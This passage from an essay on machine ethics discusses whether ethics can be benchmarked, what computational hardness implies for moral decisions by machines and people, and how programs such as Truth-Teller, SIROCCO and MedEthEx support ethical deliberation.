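Moral disagreement also makes it hard to measure how ethical a machine is. AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, sets of test items with a way of scoring the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics.

They object in particular to the use of moral dilemmas as test items. Philosophers designed the trolley problem to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so it has no agreed correct answer to grade a machine against. Some researchers have suggested taking the answers from surveys instead. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car's score on such a test would measure its agreement with the players, just as Delphi's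 92.1% measured agreement with its raters.

A benchmark for ethics itself would need moral facts as its answer key. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that this presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims can be true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. Many philosophers reject it. Emotivists think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude instead of stating a fact, and error theorists think that all moral claims are false. Even if there are moral facts, the rare situations in which a mistake could do the most harm may not appear in any test set.

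The argument holds for dilemmas, but many moral questions are not dilemmas. A program that advises an engineer to take a bribe to hide a deadly fault has failed, and a test can reveal this without settling the trolley problem. Someone who rejects moral realism can still use such a test to measure how well a machine follows a stated code, such as the engineers' own. LaCroix and Luccioni would call this measuring values rather than ethics, and they want researchers to state whose values they are measuring. That is reasonable, and it means that a high score can't certify a machine as ethical, though a low score can still expose serious faults. Tests of people also miss rare situations, since no driving test covers every emergency.

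Examiners can also grade reasoning without agreeing on the verdict, as philosophy teachers do when they mark essays, and researchers have begun to build tests for machines that work this way. Examiners can check whether an answer about Engineer A gets the facts right, mentions the exception in the disclosure rule, and addresses the best objection to its conclusion. This grading still involves moral assumptions, because somebody has to decide which considerations a good answer must include, but people can often agree on those when they can't agree on the verdict. Two engineers who disagree about whether to call the city or keep quiet could both mark down an answer that never mentioned the tenants.

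## What computational hardness shows about machines and people

Even a machine with all the relevant facts, an agreed moral theory and a common scale for values would face the hardness results, so Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible would still stand. But the claim that machines shouldn't make moral decisions needs a further premise.

One possible premise is that only an agent that always finds the best act should make moral decisions. This would disqualify people too, since they don't always find it. A more plausible premise is that whoever decides better should decide. The argument then needs a comparison between machines and people, which a theorem about machines alone can't provide. Stenseke doesn't draw the inference himself. He tells developers to aim for the best behavior that limited resources allow.

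### Ways round the worst case

Hardness results describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so hard problems can often still be solved when the input is small. Conversely, a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps for *n* acts counts as tractable, although it would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps for two acts.

Large inputs can be manageable too if they have the right structure. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in at most *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, *k* is some other feature of it, and *c* is a constant. The function *f* may grow exponentially, but it depends only on *k*, so the number of steps can stay manageable for large *n* when *k* is small.

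The relief coordinator who wants the largest possible team without feuds has a method of this kind. Her 40 volunteers make about 1.1 trillion possible teams, but if she can end all the feuds by dropping at most five people, she has at most 2⁵ = 32 cases to check. She picks any feuding pair. At least one of the two must be dropped, so she considers dropping each of them, and in both cases she repeats the step with another pair that is still feuding, for up to five rounds. With 1,000 volunteers the limit is still 32, though each case takes longer because there are more feuds to look through.

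The method works because few people have to leave. A small team doesn't help in the same way. If she wants ten people without feuds from among 1,000, she has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible teams to choose from, and most computer scientists believe that no fixed-parameter method exists when *k* is the team size. According to *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013), most known fixed-parameter methods have a reasonable *f* and remain effective where *k* is guaranteed to be small. In ethics, that guarantee has to come from knowledge of the cases, such as how many volunteers feud.

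Another option is to settle for a plan that is provably close to the best one. Suppose Engineer A has time for two meetings to warn 20 tenants, ten in each wing of the building. A meeting in either wing would reach all ten tenants there, and a meeting in the lobby would reach six from each wing. If he followed the greedy rule, he would choose the meeting that reaches the most additional tenants at each step. He would hold the lobby meeting first, which reaches 12 tenants, and then a meeting in one wing, which adds four. The total is 16, or 80% of the 20 he could have reached with a meeting in each wing.

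George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy rule always secures at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best value under certain conditions. There is a limit of *k* on the number of acts. Benefits are never negative, and adding an act never lowers the total. Returns also diminish, meaning that an act never adds more after other acts than it would have added before them. The proof runs as follows:

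1. Let *B* be the value of the best set of *k* acts, and let *G* be the gap between *B* and what the agent has achieved so far.
2. Adding every act in the best set would close the gap, because adding acts never lowers the total.
3. Since returns diminish, at least one of those *k* acts would close at least *G*/*k* on its own.
4. The greedy rule picks the act that adds most, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap.
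5. After *k* picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × *B*, which is always less than *B*/*e*, or about 37% of *B*.

The formula guarantees 75% for two acts, and the guarantee falls towards 63% as the number of acts increases. Choosing ten acts out of 40 this way takes 355 questions about how much an act would add, while checking every possible set of ten would mean comparing 847,660,528 sets. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 63% in general unless P equals NP.

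The guarantee doesn't cover the coordinator's team, because adding a volunteer who feuds with the others lowers the total. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee her even 1% of the best total. The condition of diminishing returns can also fail. Photographs of the wiring and a letter to the city might achieve a great deal together but nothing separately, so the greedy rule would select any act with a small immediate benefit before either one. Stenseke lists other problems for which even approximation is NP-hard, including some from game theory.

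An agent can also set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If one plan in 20 is good enough and the agent samples plans at random, it needs 20 tries on average, whether there are a thousand plans or a quadrillion. The chance of finding none in 90 tries is about 1%. Satisficing helps much less when acceptable plans are rare. The trustee who has to spend exactly £10,000 would accept any set of grants that adds up to that amount, but finding one is still NP-hard.

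### How far from the best is acceptable

Stenseke mostly sets approximation aside because someone would have to justify how far a machine's solution may fall short of the best one. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50, where a mathematical guarantee of getting 50 doesn't make that result morally acceptable.

Moral theorists might reply that people need only do what is permissible, which can be less than the best. Stenseke answers that this doesn't solve the problem, because the theorists must still say which approximations are permissible and why.

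A percentage also depends on what counts as zero. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are in danger, and a plan saves 63 of them. The plan achieves 63% of the best possible result if value means lives saved, but 96% if it means the number of townspeople alive afterwards. So a guarantee of "at least 63% of the best" means very little unless the designer says what she is measuring.

Stenseke is right that someone has to defend the threshold, but this is a moral task, not a computational one, and it also arises when people make the decisions. A hospital has to decide how many mistakes it will tolerate from a doctor before it retrains her. Some thresholds don't refer to the best option at all. Engineer A can check whether a plan meets the standard "warn every tenant in immediate danger" without comparing it to other plans.

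Limited computing power excuses only some second-best choices. If Engineer A stops searching after a day because the tenants are in danger, he may never find the best plan, and nobody could fairly blame him. He would not have that excuse if he had already found two equally easy plans, one reaching 16 tenants and the other 20, and chose the one that reached 16. Some philosophers, such as Michael Slote, have defended a form of consequentialism that can permit a good enough outcome even when a better one is available. They need a moral argument for this, because the difficulty of searching can't justify choosing the worse of two plans already found.

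### Whether people face the same limits

*Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* explains the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that every mechanical procedure for solving problems is equivalent to a computation by a Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer. If human thinking is such a procedure, people can't solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. The limits on how fast problems can be solved very probably apply to people too. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) says that his intractability results likely hold for humans, and that no human mind seems able to solve intractable problems in a way that would violate the conjecture that P differs from NP.

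People are much worse than computers at exhaustive search. Someone who judged one plan a second could compare every combination of 14 acts in an eight-hour day. A computer that judged a billion a second could do the same for 44 acts.

People handle some hard problems well. In psychology experiments, people asked to draw the shortest round trip through 10 or 20 points on a page often come close to the best route, although the problem is NP-hard in general. But computers are better at this too. By 2006, researchers had used them to find the shortest round trip through 85,900 points and to prove that no shorter one exists.

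A defender of human judgement such as Passamonti could reply that human thinking isn't computation. Stenseke accepts that anyone who sees humans as primarily cultural, social and spiritual beings may find his perspective irrelevant to human morality. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't refute the view that thinking isn't computation, because it leaves open whether all thinking is mechanical. Hardness results aren't evidence for that view either, and neither was the halting theorem. Its defenders would also have to show that the non-computational part of thinking leads to better decisions, because people might be conscious in a way that no machine could be and still be bad at choosing relief teams.

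Cognitive scientists often reason in the other direction, from the limits of the brain to what it could be computing. According to the Tractable Cognition Thesis, human mental abilities require only a realistic amount of computation, so a theory of planning is wrong if it implies that people compare 2⁵⁰ plans in a single morning.

Many researchers take "realistic" to mean polynomial time. Iris van Rooij, in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), argues that this may be too strict because it could rule out true theories. She proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead, under which people could solve some NP-hard problems when the right feature of the input is small. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence from categorization, language and social reasoning, and describes several cases that fit her proposal but not the polynomial-time version. In one case of social reasoning,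 though, the tasks people found hard were not the ones that were hard to compute, so complexity is an unreliable guide to which decisions people will get wrong.

Analogy is relevant here because the engineers' Board relied on comparisons with earlier cases. In *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues use a model of analogy to study where intractability comes from. They point out that many models of thinking are intractable if they have to work for every possible input, but may become tractable for a restricted range of inputs. A person who compares two engineering cases doesn't need a method that would work for any two situations.

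This makes it harder to claim that people have a computational advantage in ethics. If people judge certain moral cases well, and their thinking is computation, then some practical method exists for those cases and a machine could in principle run it. Programmers may be unable to write the method down, because perhaps nobody knows it. But a machine might learn it from examples, and Stenseke says that recent progress in machine learning is a reason to take his theoretical results "with a pinch of salt".

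### What a moral theory can ask of its followers

Stenseke extends the Tractable Cognition Thesis to ethics. His Moral Tractability Thesis holds that tractability constrains moral behavior, problem-solving and cognition, given some reasonable model of how people think about morality. He leaves "reasonable" vague on purpose, because researchers don't agree on what kind of computer the brain is.

He proposes using the thesis partly as a standard for moral theories. He thinks a theory meant to guide people should be revised if it requires them to solve problems they can't solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have.

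The standard resembles the principle that "ought" implies "can", but "can" is ambiguous here. Someone locked out of a building can press the right six digits on the keypad, but if she doesn't know the code, she can't reliably let herself in. Similarly, Engineer A may be able to carry out the best plan without being able to work out that it is the best. A theory that requires him to do what is best doesn't require an impossible act, but it may require him to identify an act he has no way of identifying. Stenseke's standard is plausible as a test of whether a theory gives useful guidance, but less convincing as a test of whether the theory is true.

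The standard also implies that whether a theory is too demanding depends on who follows it. A calculation that would be unfair to expect of Engineer A might be easy for a computer, so a theory could be too demanding for people but reasonable for machines, which would then be better able to follow it.

Stenseke suggests that computational hardness can also help in judging responsibility. Suppose one engineer misses a fault that only a month of tests would have revealed, and another misses one because he never opened the fuse box. The first lacked the time to find the fault, which counts in his favor. The second had everything he needed, so it is fair to hold him responsible.

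Many consequentialists would say that Stenseke's standard doesn't apply to their theory, because the theory is meant as a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and not as a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The same distinction applies to investing. The best shares to buy are those that will bring the highest return, but "buy the shares with the highest future return" is useless advice, and a sensible investor might buy a broad fund instead.

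Stenseke's example is act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, he notes that people would do more good if they didn't try to follow it. A theory is called self-effacing when its own standard implies that people shouldn't try to follow it.

His thesis tells a story about two robots: Benthamizer, which calculates every possible outcome before it acts, and KantBot, which follows fixed rules. When a fire breaks out in the town square, KantBot starts the evacuation while Benthamizer is still calculating. Even by Benthamizer's own criterion, KantBot's procedure is better in a fire. When the town has plenty of time, however, Benthamizer works out a fair and efficient way to share its resources. The townspeople later have Benthamizer upgraded to follow rules. It becomes more efficient but misses some opportunities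 that its long calculations would have found.

A consequentialist needs a reason to believe that any procedure she uses does well by the criterion. Stenseke argues that if there is a highest possible moral value, some procedure must achieve as much of it as an agent's resources allow. This holds for a machine with finite memory, because it can run only finitely many programs. But finding the best one could be harder than the original problem. It is more practical to run two procedures on the same thousand past cases and keep the one with better results. That requires a way to score the results, but nobody has to know the best possible act in any of the cases.

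### When hardness would favor a person

Stenseke acknowledges that his analysis doesn't cover guilt, shame, empathy or the institutions that support moral life, and that any conclusions about human morality rest on speculative assumptions. He also doubts that engineers can learn much about a self-driving car from complexity theory unless they base the analysis on that particular car's capacities. With social robots, people worry mostly about deception, dignity and trust, which have little to do with the formal problems he studies.

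He also considers machines only in isolation, not working with people. He suggests that some problems may be tractable for machines but not for people, and vice versa. Taken strictly, this is hard to reconcile with the Invariance Thesis, a widely accepted view that he uses elsewhere. The thesis holds that the speeds of any two reasonable kinds of computer differ by at most a polynomial factor. If brains are computers of such a kind, the same problems are tractable for people and machines.

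The suggestion makes more sense as a claim about practical difficulty. A nurse may notice that a patient is frightened even if nobody has recorded it, and a program can compare millions of staff rotas overnight. People and programs can also divide the work, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A program might search for a set of steps that satisfies every rule in a long code of ethics, and Engineer A could then confirm that it does. Confirming that no better set exists would be much harder for him.

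Anyone who argues that hardness favors a human decider would have to show that some of the decisions are large and unstructured, with no good enough approximation available, and that people choose better than machines in those cases when given the same information and time. If people did better only because they knew more, giving the machine that information might be enough. If they did better because they used good rules of thumb, a programmer could try to copy the rules.

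The hardness results give no reason to expect people to have an advantage over machines. With 60 acts that interact in arbitrary ways, neither Engineer A nor a computer can compare every plan, so both have to use shortcuts. Experiments would have to show whose shortcuts are better. There may be good reasons to leave a decision to people even if the machine's shortcuts are better, but complexity theory doesn't provide them.

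## SIROCCO and other early programs that helped people reason about ethics

One shortcut in ethics is to compare a new case with old ones, as the engineers' Board does. Computer scientists call it case-based reasoning when a program retrieves similar past cases and compares them with the new one. In the 1990s Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Pittsburgh, began to apply this method to ethics. Their programs find or compare cases and leave the decision to the user.

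Medical ethicists had recently revived casuistry, the practice of approaching moral problems by comparing them with clearer cases. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, took their inspiration partly from a procedure by one of these ethicists, Carson Strong:

1. Identify the principles and professional duties that apply.
2. List the possible courses of action.
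3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ.
4. For each course of action, find a paradigm, which is a real or imagined case where that action would be justified.
5. Work out which paradigm the new case is closest to.

Their first program, Truth-Teller, does only the kind of comparison that step 5 requires, and only for dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

### How Truth-Teller compares two cases

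In one of the program's cases, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore it.

Somebody first has to describe both cases in a form the program can use. The description names the person who must decide whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else it would affect. In Terry's case these are Terry, the league authorities, and the children on his own and other teams. It also gives the relationships between these people, from a catalogue of about 80, the actions open to the decider, and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under one of four headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing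 benefit and avoiding harm. Truth-Teller then works in four phases:

1. It aligns the cases by pairing similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. Both reasons fall under fairness, so they form a pair. Terry's wish to set the children an example of honesty has no partner in Victor's case, so it counts as a difference.
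2. It labels the reasons to show how strong they are. The fairness reason is stronger for Victor, because a client depends on a lawyer's honesty more than an opposing team depends on a coach's.
3. It sorts the pair of cases into one of five kinds of comparison, and selects the similarities and differences that suit that kind.
4. It turns the selection into English.

The resulting text contains one argument that Victor has the stronger case for honesty and another that Terry does. Victor's client trusts him, while Terry would be setting an example to the children, and silence would probably bring his team only a small advantage. Terry's two reasons for honesty are also altruistic and supported by principles, whereas Victor might own up partly to win the client's goodwill. The program doesn't add these points up or tell either man what to do.

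It can compare reasons without giving them scores. One reason counts as stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. If two reasons are equally critical, but one involves more trust and the other more altruism, neither is stronger. Many pairs therefore stay unranked, like the careers in accounting and skydiving.

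Truth-Teller also adapts its text to the cases. In a third case, a man wanted for murder asks Josh where the man's ex-wife lives. When the program compares Josh with Victor, it first reports that Josh's decision is a matter of life and death, which makes the two dilemmas hard to compare. It then lists Josh's and Victor's reasons without arguing about who has the better case for honesty.

### What ethicists thought of the comparisons

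Five ethicists graded the program's texts from 1 to 10, as if they were marking short answers by undergraduates. They received 20 of its texts, on random pairs of cases, mixed with two written by people, a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics. They knew that the set included both kinds but not how many of each. They then graded, as a set, five more of the program's texts, each comparing Victor with somebody else.

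| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, on random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The program did worse than people on average, but two of its texts beat the weaker human text on all three measures. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a proper comparison, and the people hadn't written about the same pairs of cases as the program. Strong himself took part in the evaluation, so the graders may have been friendlier to the method than most ethicists would be. The grades in the last row may be higher because the graders had a better view of the task and could see the program treat Victor's case differently depending on what it was compared with.

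Several graders complained that Truth-Teller did not use hypotheticals. It could not test, for instance, whether Terry's duty would change if Sammie were one day too old instead of three months. The graders also tended to doubt its broader matches. One objected to the program matching gaining professional status with making money because both produce a benefit.

These grades measure the quality of the texts. Nobody tested whether Victor would make a better decision after reading one.

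### SIROCCO, step by step

Truth-Teller can compare only the cases it is given, but Engineer A is more likely to need help finding the right ones. McLaren's second program, SIROCCO (the "System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes"), searches the Board's opinions for relevant cases and code provisions. NSPE created the Board in 1954, and its panel of seven licensed engineers has issued more than 650 opinions.

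Suppose that Engineer A's problem is new and that SIROCCO's collection includes the two older cases about the missing safety supervisor and the home inspector's report. The invented, simplified run below shows how the method works.

The user first writes the facts in a restricted language with a fixed set of phrases for what people did or knew, and labels each fact to show when it happened.

| Fact | Time | Transcription |
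|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | The owner hires Engineer A to inspect a building |
| 2 | Same time as 1 | The owner requires Engineer A to keep the report confidential |
| 3 | After 2 | The owner tells Engineer A about faults in the building |
| 4 | After 3 | Engineer A knows that the faults could injure the tenants |
| 5 | After 4 | Engineer A tells the owner about the danger |
| 6 | After 5 | Engineer A does not tell the authorities |

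The fixed phrases matter because people describe the same event in different ways. One opinion might use "retain" and another "engage" for a client hiring an engineer, and a program that compared words could miss the similarity. The time labels matter morally because an engineer who promised secrecy before he knew of any danger is in a different position from one who promised it afterwards.

SIROCCO then makes a quick search for cases with similar facts, ignoring their order and who did what to whom. Even if the collection held 650 cases with six facts each, checking them all against six facts in a new case would take only 23,400 comparisons. The supervisor case would match well, because that engineer also worked for a client, knew of a danger, told the client about it and took the matter no further. But the search is crude and can't distinguish an engineer who warns a client from a client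 who warns an engineer.

The program therefore examines the structure of the best candidates more slowly, looking for a consistent way to pair the people and events in each old case with those in the new one. If it pairs the old client with the owner, it has to do so throughout, and the paired events should happen in the same order. In the supervisor case, Engineer A corresponds to the earlier engineer, the owner to the client who wouldn't pay, and the tenants to the people at risk on the building site.

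The number of possible pairings in this stage can grow exponentially with the number of facts. Two cases with six facts each can be paired in 13,327 ways, including those that leave some facts unpaired. With 20 facts each, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair all of them, and more if some can be left unpaired. SIROCCO uses heuristic search, which extends the most promising partial matches first and tries to avoid the rest. It also saves time by running this slow stage only on cases that did well in the quick one.

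A good match shows only that two situations are alike. To identify which facts mattered to the Board, SIROCCO uses records of how the Board tied an abstract principle to the facts of a particular case. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) calls these records operationalizations. In the supervisor case, the record might link the provision on public safety to the facts that the engineer knew of a danger, the client refused to deal with it, and the engineer carried on.

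These links define the principle by examples, which is called an extensional definition. An intensional definition of "endangering the public" would state the conditions that an act has to meet, and McLaren thinks it is difficult or impossible to write one that people could apply by deduction. SIROCCO can suggest the provision on safety without such a definition, because Engineer A's case contains facts like those to which the Board has applied that provision before. The links also keep the program from giving too much weight to facts that nearly every case shares, such as a client hiring an engineer.

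For Engineer A, the output might look like this:

- Code provisions: hold public safety paramount; do not disclose a client's affairs without consent; disclosure is permitted where the law or the code requires it.
- Past cases: the engineer who gave way over the safety supervisor; the home inspector who sent a buyer's report to the estate agents.
- Further considerations: the duties of safety and confidentiality may conflict here, and the Board has given priority to safety when an engineer knew of a danger.

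Engineer A gets no verdict, and the two past cases support opposite conclusions, the first favouring safety and the second confidentiality. The engineer has to judge whether the faulty wiring is more like the dangerous building site in the first case or the minor faults in the second.

### How well SIROCCO finds relevant material

McLaren tested SIROCCO against two other programs. The first was a version of SIROCCO without the operationalizations. This kind of test, called an ablation experiment, removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. The second was a full-text retrieval program, which works from the text of the cases and has no record of how the Board used its principles.

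SIROCCO predicted which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem better than both a version of itself that didn't use the operationalizations and a full-text program. The first comparison is more informative because the two versions differed only in their use of the operationalizations. It supports McLaren's hypothesis that the way experts tied principles to facts in old cases helps to predict what matters in new ones. The second comparison is between two whole programs, and the full-text program is more practical in that nobody needs to transcribe anything for it.

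SIROCCO still did worse than an ethics board at the same task. An engineer can use its list of provisions as a starting point but can't assume that a provision is irrelevant just because the program left it out.

These results give some support to the claim that AI can aid ethical deliberation, because SIROCCO does its easier task well enough to be useful. But a program can influence a moral decision through what it leaves out, even if it never recommends anything. If SIROCCO had found only the home inspector's case, Engineer A might have concluded that the Board would want him to keep quiet.

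### Why SIROCCO gives no verdict

McLaren wanted to give people the basic information they could use to answer an ethical question and argue for their answer. Because of his doubts about deduction, he didn't try to make SIROCCO decide the answer itself. *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* adds that the main ethical theories are all difficult to turn into programs without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation.

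These are good reasons not to deduce a verdict from the code of ethics, but SIROCCO could have produced one in other ways, such as by copying the Board's verdict from the closest past case. Those verdicts would sometimes have been right, and advice that agrees with earlier decisions is useful to people who expect the Board to judge them. So SIROCCO's designer could have made it give verdicts and chose not to.

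The choice was sensible for these cases, because copying a verdict from one case to another works badly when a small difference between them reverses the verdict, as the seriousness of the faults did for the home inspector. A copied verdict would also hide that difference from an engineer, who might notice it by reading both cases.

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, compares what Truth-Teller and SIROCCO do to what a lawyer does when researching an engineering firm's possible liability. He suggests that the two programs would be more useful together, since SIROCCO finds cases and Truth-Teller compares them. But the programs describe cases differently, so someone would have to transcribe each case twice.

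### What the method costs

Transcription takes the most work. A user has to learn the restricted language and rewrite each new problem in it, and somebody must also transcribe every past opinion, including the links between principles and facts. McLaren's group built a web tool to help people do this consistently, but two careful people might still transcribe the same case differently, and the program would then retrieve different material for each.

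Transcription also leaves the frame problem to the user. Engineer A has to realize that the wiring matters before he can enter it. If he records only that he inspected the structure and found it sound, SIROCCO has no basis for retrieving anything about danger. Engineers who overlook such facts may be the ones who most need help.

The program also covers only engineering. A version for nurses would need its own code of ethics, vocabulary and collection of cases, as well as a body like the engineers' Board, whose members explain their decisions in writing. Many people face moral problems that no such body has considered.

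The past opinions that SIROCCO relies on can be outdated or mistaken. In *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, its list of published opinions, NSPE warns that those from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. SIROCCO might recommend an outdated reading of the code if a link is based on a provision that engineers have since rewritten. A program that learns what is relevant from the Board's opinions will also tend to repeat the Board's mistakes, just as Delphi repeated its raters' prejudices.

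New technology can leave the program without a close precedent. The Board's Case 24-2 concerns engineers' use of artificial intelligence. In a collection that ended in the 1990s, the closest match might have been Case 90-6, on computer-aided drafting, which the society files under competence and the signing of documents. That case is a reasonable place to start, but someone would have to decide whether software that proposes a design raises the same problem as software that draws one.

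Language models have since made transcription much easier, because a person now has to check the transcription rather than write it. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a program that builds on McLaren's method and uses a language model to extract the facts, roles, duties and events from a case. For Case 24-2, the program extracted more than 130 items. The user corrected five definitions and one causal link, and approved three new categories.

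Tests on the Board's own cases suggest that structured descriptions are still worth having. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) measured how often structured methods found the precedents that the Board had cited in 119 cases. These methods found them at three to eight times the rate of random selection, and also beat a method that compared the sections of each opinion by the overall similarity of their text. They may still miss many precedents. If random selection found 5% of them, the structured methods would find between 15% and 40%. However, the measure counts a relevant case as a mistake if the Board didn't cite it.

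*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a second study, in which people with engineering training judged all five of the program's ways of presenting a case to be helpful. That is encouraging, but people can find an analysis helpful without making better decisions. When ethicists graded Truth-Teller's texts in 1995, their grades also did not show whether the texts improved people's decisions.

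### MedEthEx: an assistant that recommends an act

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen were more willing to let a program answer ethical questions. They thought ethics might be defined well enough for this in narrow subjects where experts agreed.

In 2005 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen programmed a simple form of act utilitarianism. For each act, the user enters how strongly each affected person would feel pleasure or displeasure, on a scale from 2 to −2, how long the feeling would last, and how probable it is. The program multiplies the three numbers for each person and adds up the results. Suppose a warning is certain to give one tenant two days of mild worry (−1) and has a 10% chance of bringing another tenant 30 days of great relief (2). The total is (−1 × 2 × 1) + (2 × 30 × 0.1) = 4, so the warning is better than silence by this measure if silence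 scores zero. They thought such a program could advise people by prompting them to consider more options and more of the people affected. But they recognized the standard objection that act utilitarianism can sacrifice one person's rights to increase the total.

Their next program, MedEthEx, combines three duties to handle one type of medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, and promote the patient's welfare can conflict here. For each option, the program gives each duty a whole number from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. It then subtracts one option's numbers from the other's and applies a rule to the differences.

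The program learned this rule from examples. With so few duties and values, there are only 18 possible cases in which one option is better than the other. The designers gave the program four of them with the correct answers. They also gave it the same four with the options reversed, as examples of wrong answers. It started from the hypothesis that each option is always better than the other, which fits all the right answers and all the wrong ones. It then narrowed the hypothesis until it excluded the wrong answers and kept the right ones. In words, the result was:

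> Try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously reduce the patient's welfare.

Three invented patients show how the rule works. Each understands the situation and is under no pressure from other people.

| Reason for refusing | Effect of going without treatment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A settled religious conviction | Death | Accept the refusal |
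| An irrational fear of injections | A dangerous infection | Try again |
| An irrational fear of injections | A small benefit lost, but no harm | Accept the refusal |

The rule also gave the answers that ethicists favored in the other 14 cases, though this was a very small test. The designers could have written out all 18 answers by hand in a table of situations and acts, like one a rule-following robot might use, but the rule also supplies a reason for each recommendation. The designers believe that nobody had stated the rule before, although it was implicit in the ethicists' judgements.

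The answer key came from a 1989 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the designers assumed that other bioethicists would agree with it. So the test measures agreement with experts. This is a better standard than agreement with the public when the experts have thought harder about the cases, but it gives no guidance when the experts disagree. Wallach counts 16 cases instead of 18. He admires the program's logic but calls its subject "a very confined ethical universe".

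MedEthEx seems to do what McLaren thought too difficult, since it applies a principle by deduction. But it can do so only because the user has already interpreted the facts of the case in the principle's abstract terms. The program asks questions about the case and converts the answers into numbers. To answer, the user has to judge whether the patient understands the situation, whether pain or medication is affecting the decision, and whether a fear is irrational. A doctor who thinks no sensible person would refuse the treatment may answer that the patient isn't fully autonomous, and the program will then support trying again to persuade the patient.

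*Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) groups MedEthEx with SIROCCO as a program that assists human decisions. The grouping is fair because the doctor can reject MedEthEx's recommendation, but the two programs help in very different ways. SIROCCO's user has to read the cases to benefit from it, while a busy doctor could follow MedEthEx's advice without thinking about the patient.

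The designers also used this rule in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters when each dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how many hours each effect would take to develop. EthEl raises the scores for harm and lost benefit as the hours pass. It uses the rule to decide when to remind the patient and, if the patient keeps refusing, when to contact the doctor.

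EthEl is a moral decider, because nobody reviews its answer before it acts. Its rule came from cases about whether to go on talking to a patient, and the designers treat contacting a doctor as equivalent to talking to the patient again because both involve the same three duties. But contacting a doctor, unlike another conversation with the patient, also affects her privacy. None of the rule's three numbers measures privacy separately, so if privacy matters here, a person has to notice that and change the program.

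## How an AI assistant for ethical deliberation can be built

MedEthEx had three fixed duties, and SIROCCO covered a single profession. Philosophers and computer scientists have since proposed more general designs, some of them for users who disagree about ethics. The table compares six of these designs by what people put in, what the system does, what it produces, and where people use their own judgement.

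| Design | What people put in | What the system does | What comes out | Where people use judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial moral advisor | Their values | Applies the values to facts it gathers | A ranked list of options | Choosing values, then accepting or rejecting the advice |
| Socratic assistant | A first answer, with reasons | Checks evidence, concepts and logic | Questions | At every step |
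| Group model | Choices in many test cases | Predicts what people would choose if they were informed and unbiased | A prediction to compare with a decision | Choosing the test cases, and reacting when the prediction differs |
| Computational reflective equilibrium | Principles, and judgements about cases | Finds conflicts between them | A revised set of principles | Deciding which side of a conflict to change |
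| SACRE | Policies from the public, experts and moral theories | Scores how well the policies agree | The policy with the highest total | Choosing which policies to include |
| AIMED | A problem and a guiding principle | Helps to draft rules | Several draft rules | Stating the principle, and choosing a rule without AI |

### An advisor that applies the user's values

People often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. Someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes a program that would gather such facts and rank the user's options by how well they meet her moral criteria.

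The advisor gives conditional advice of the form "if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do". Giubilini and Savulescu based the design on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge described by the philosopher Roderick Firth. The observer knows every non-moral fact, has no interests or passions that could bias it, and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which doesn't judge from any particular person's point of view, the advisor would work from its user's principles, so it would tell a utilitarian one thing and a Catholic another. Someone who wants to be a good Catholic, but doesn't know what that requires, could choose a version that Catholic experts had helped to program.

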